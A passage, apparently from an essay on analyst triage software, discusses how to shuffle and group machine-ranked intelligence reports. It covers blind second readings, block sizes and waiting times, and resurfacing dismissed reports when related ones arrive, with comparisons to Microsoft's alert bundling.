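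The five extra readings take 15 minutes, in which an analyst would otherwise find a quarter of a relevant report on average. The second analyst shouldn't be able to tell which reports a colleague has forwarded, so the software should mix in some dismissed ones. Adding five dismissed reports from the top 100 would double the extra reading time and give a small chance of recovering a relevant report that the first analyst wrongly dismissed.

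### Urgent reports and reports that belong together

Blocks cause delays when reports keep arriving. At three minutes per report, a block of 50 takes two and a half hours. A report that arrives partway through waits an average of 75 minutes for the next block to begin and another 75 for its turn. Large security centers expect to assess an incident within five to ten minutes, and Microsoft's system typically updates its scores in five seconds, so blocks of 50 would be useless there. Blocks of 20 would cut the average wait to an hour, but they would reveal each report's rank more precisely.

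An intelligence agency could let urgent reports skip the blocks. If the rule depends on content, such as a named place and a date within the next two days, analysts can't infer a report's score from the fact that it skipped ahead.

Shuffling also separates reports that belong together. In a shuffled block of 50, two reports on the same event are an average of 17 places apart, or about 50 minutes of reading. In a shuffled batch of 200, they are 67 places apart, or more than three hours. The analyst in the Ariane study missed a contradiction between two documents he had opened within about half an hour of each other. The software should therefore group related reports first, as Microsoft's queue does with alerts, and then shuffle the groups.

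Grouping matters even more below the cutoff. If two reports matter only in combination, a model that scores them separately may rank both below 200. Interleaving ten random reports from the bottom 800 would include both in only about one queue in 7,100. In Microsoft's system, evidence from several alerts adds up within a bundle, so a group of individually weak reports could rise above the cutoff if the software recognizes that they are related.

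Some connections between reports appear only after an analyst has dismissed one of them. In the Ariane study, early articles said that the explosion had ended the satellites' program, and only later ones reported that all four satellites would be rebuilt. Microsoft rescores an incident whenever a new alert joins it. A triage system could likewise return a dismissed report to the queue when a related one arrives, with the old verdict hidden until the analyst has judged the two together. Analysts would then do a blind second reading only when new information gave them a reason to look again.
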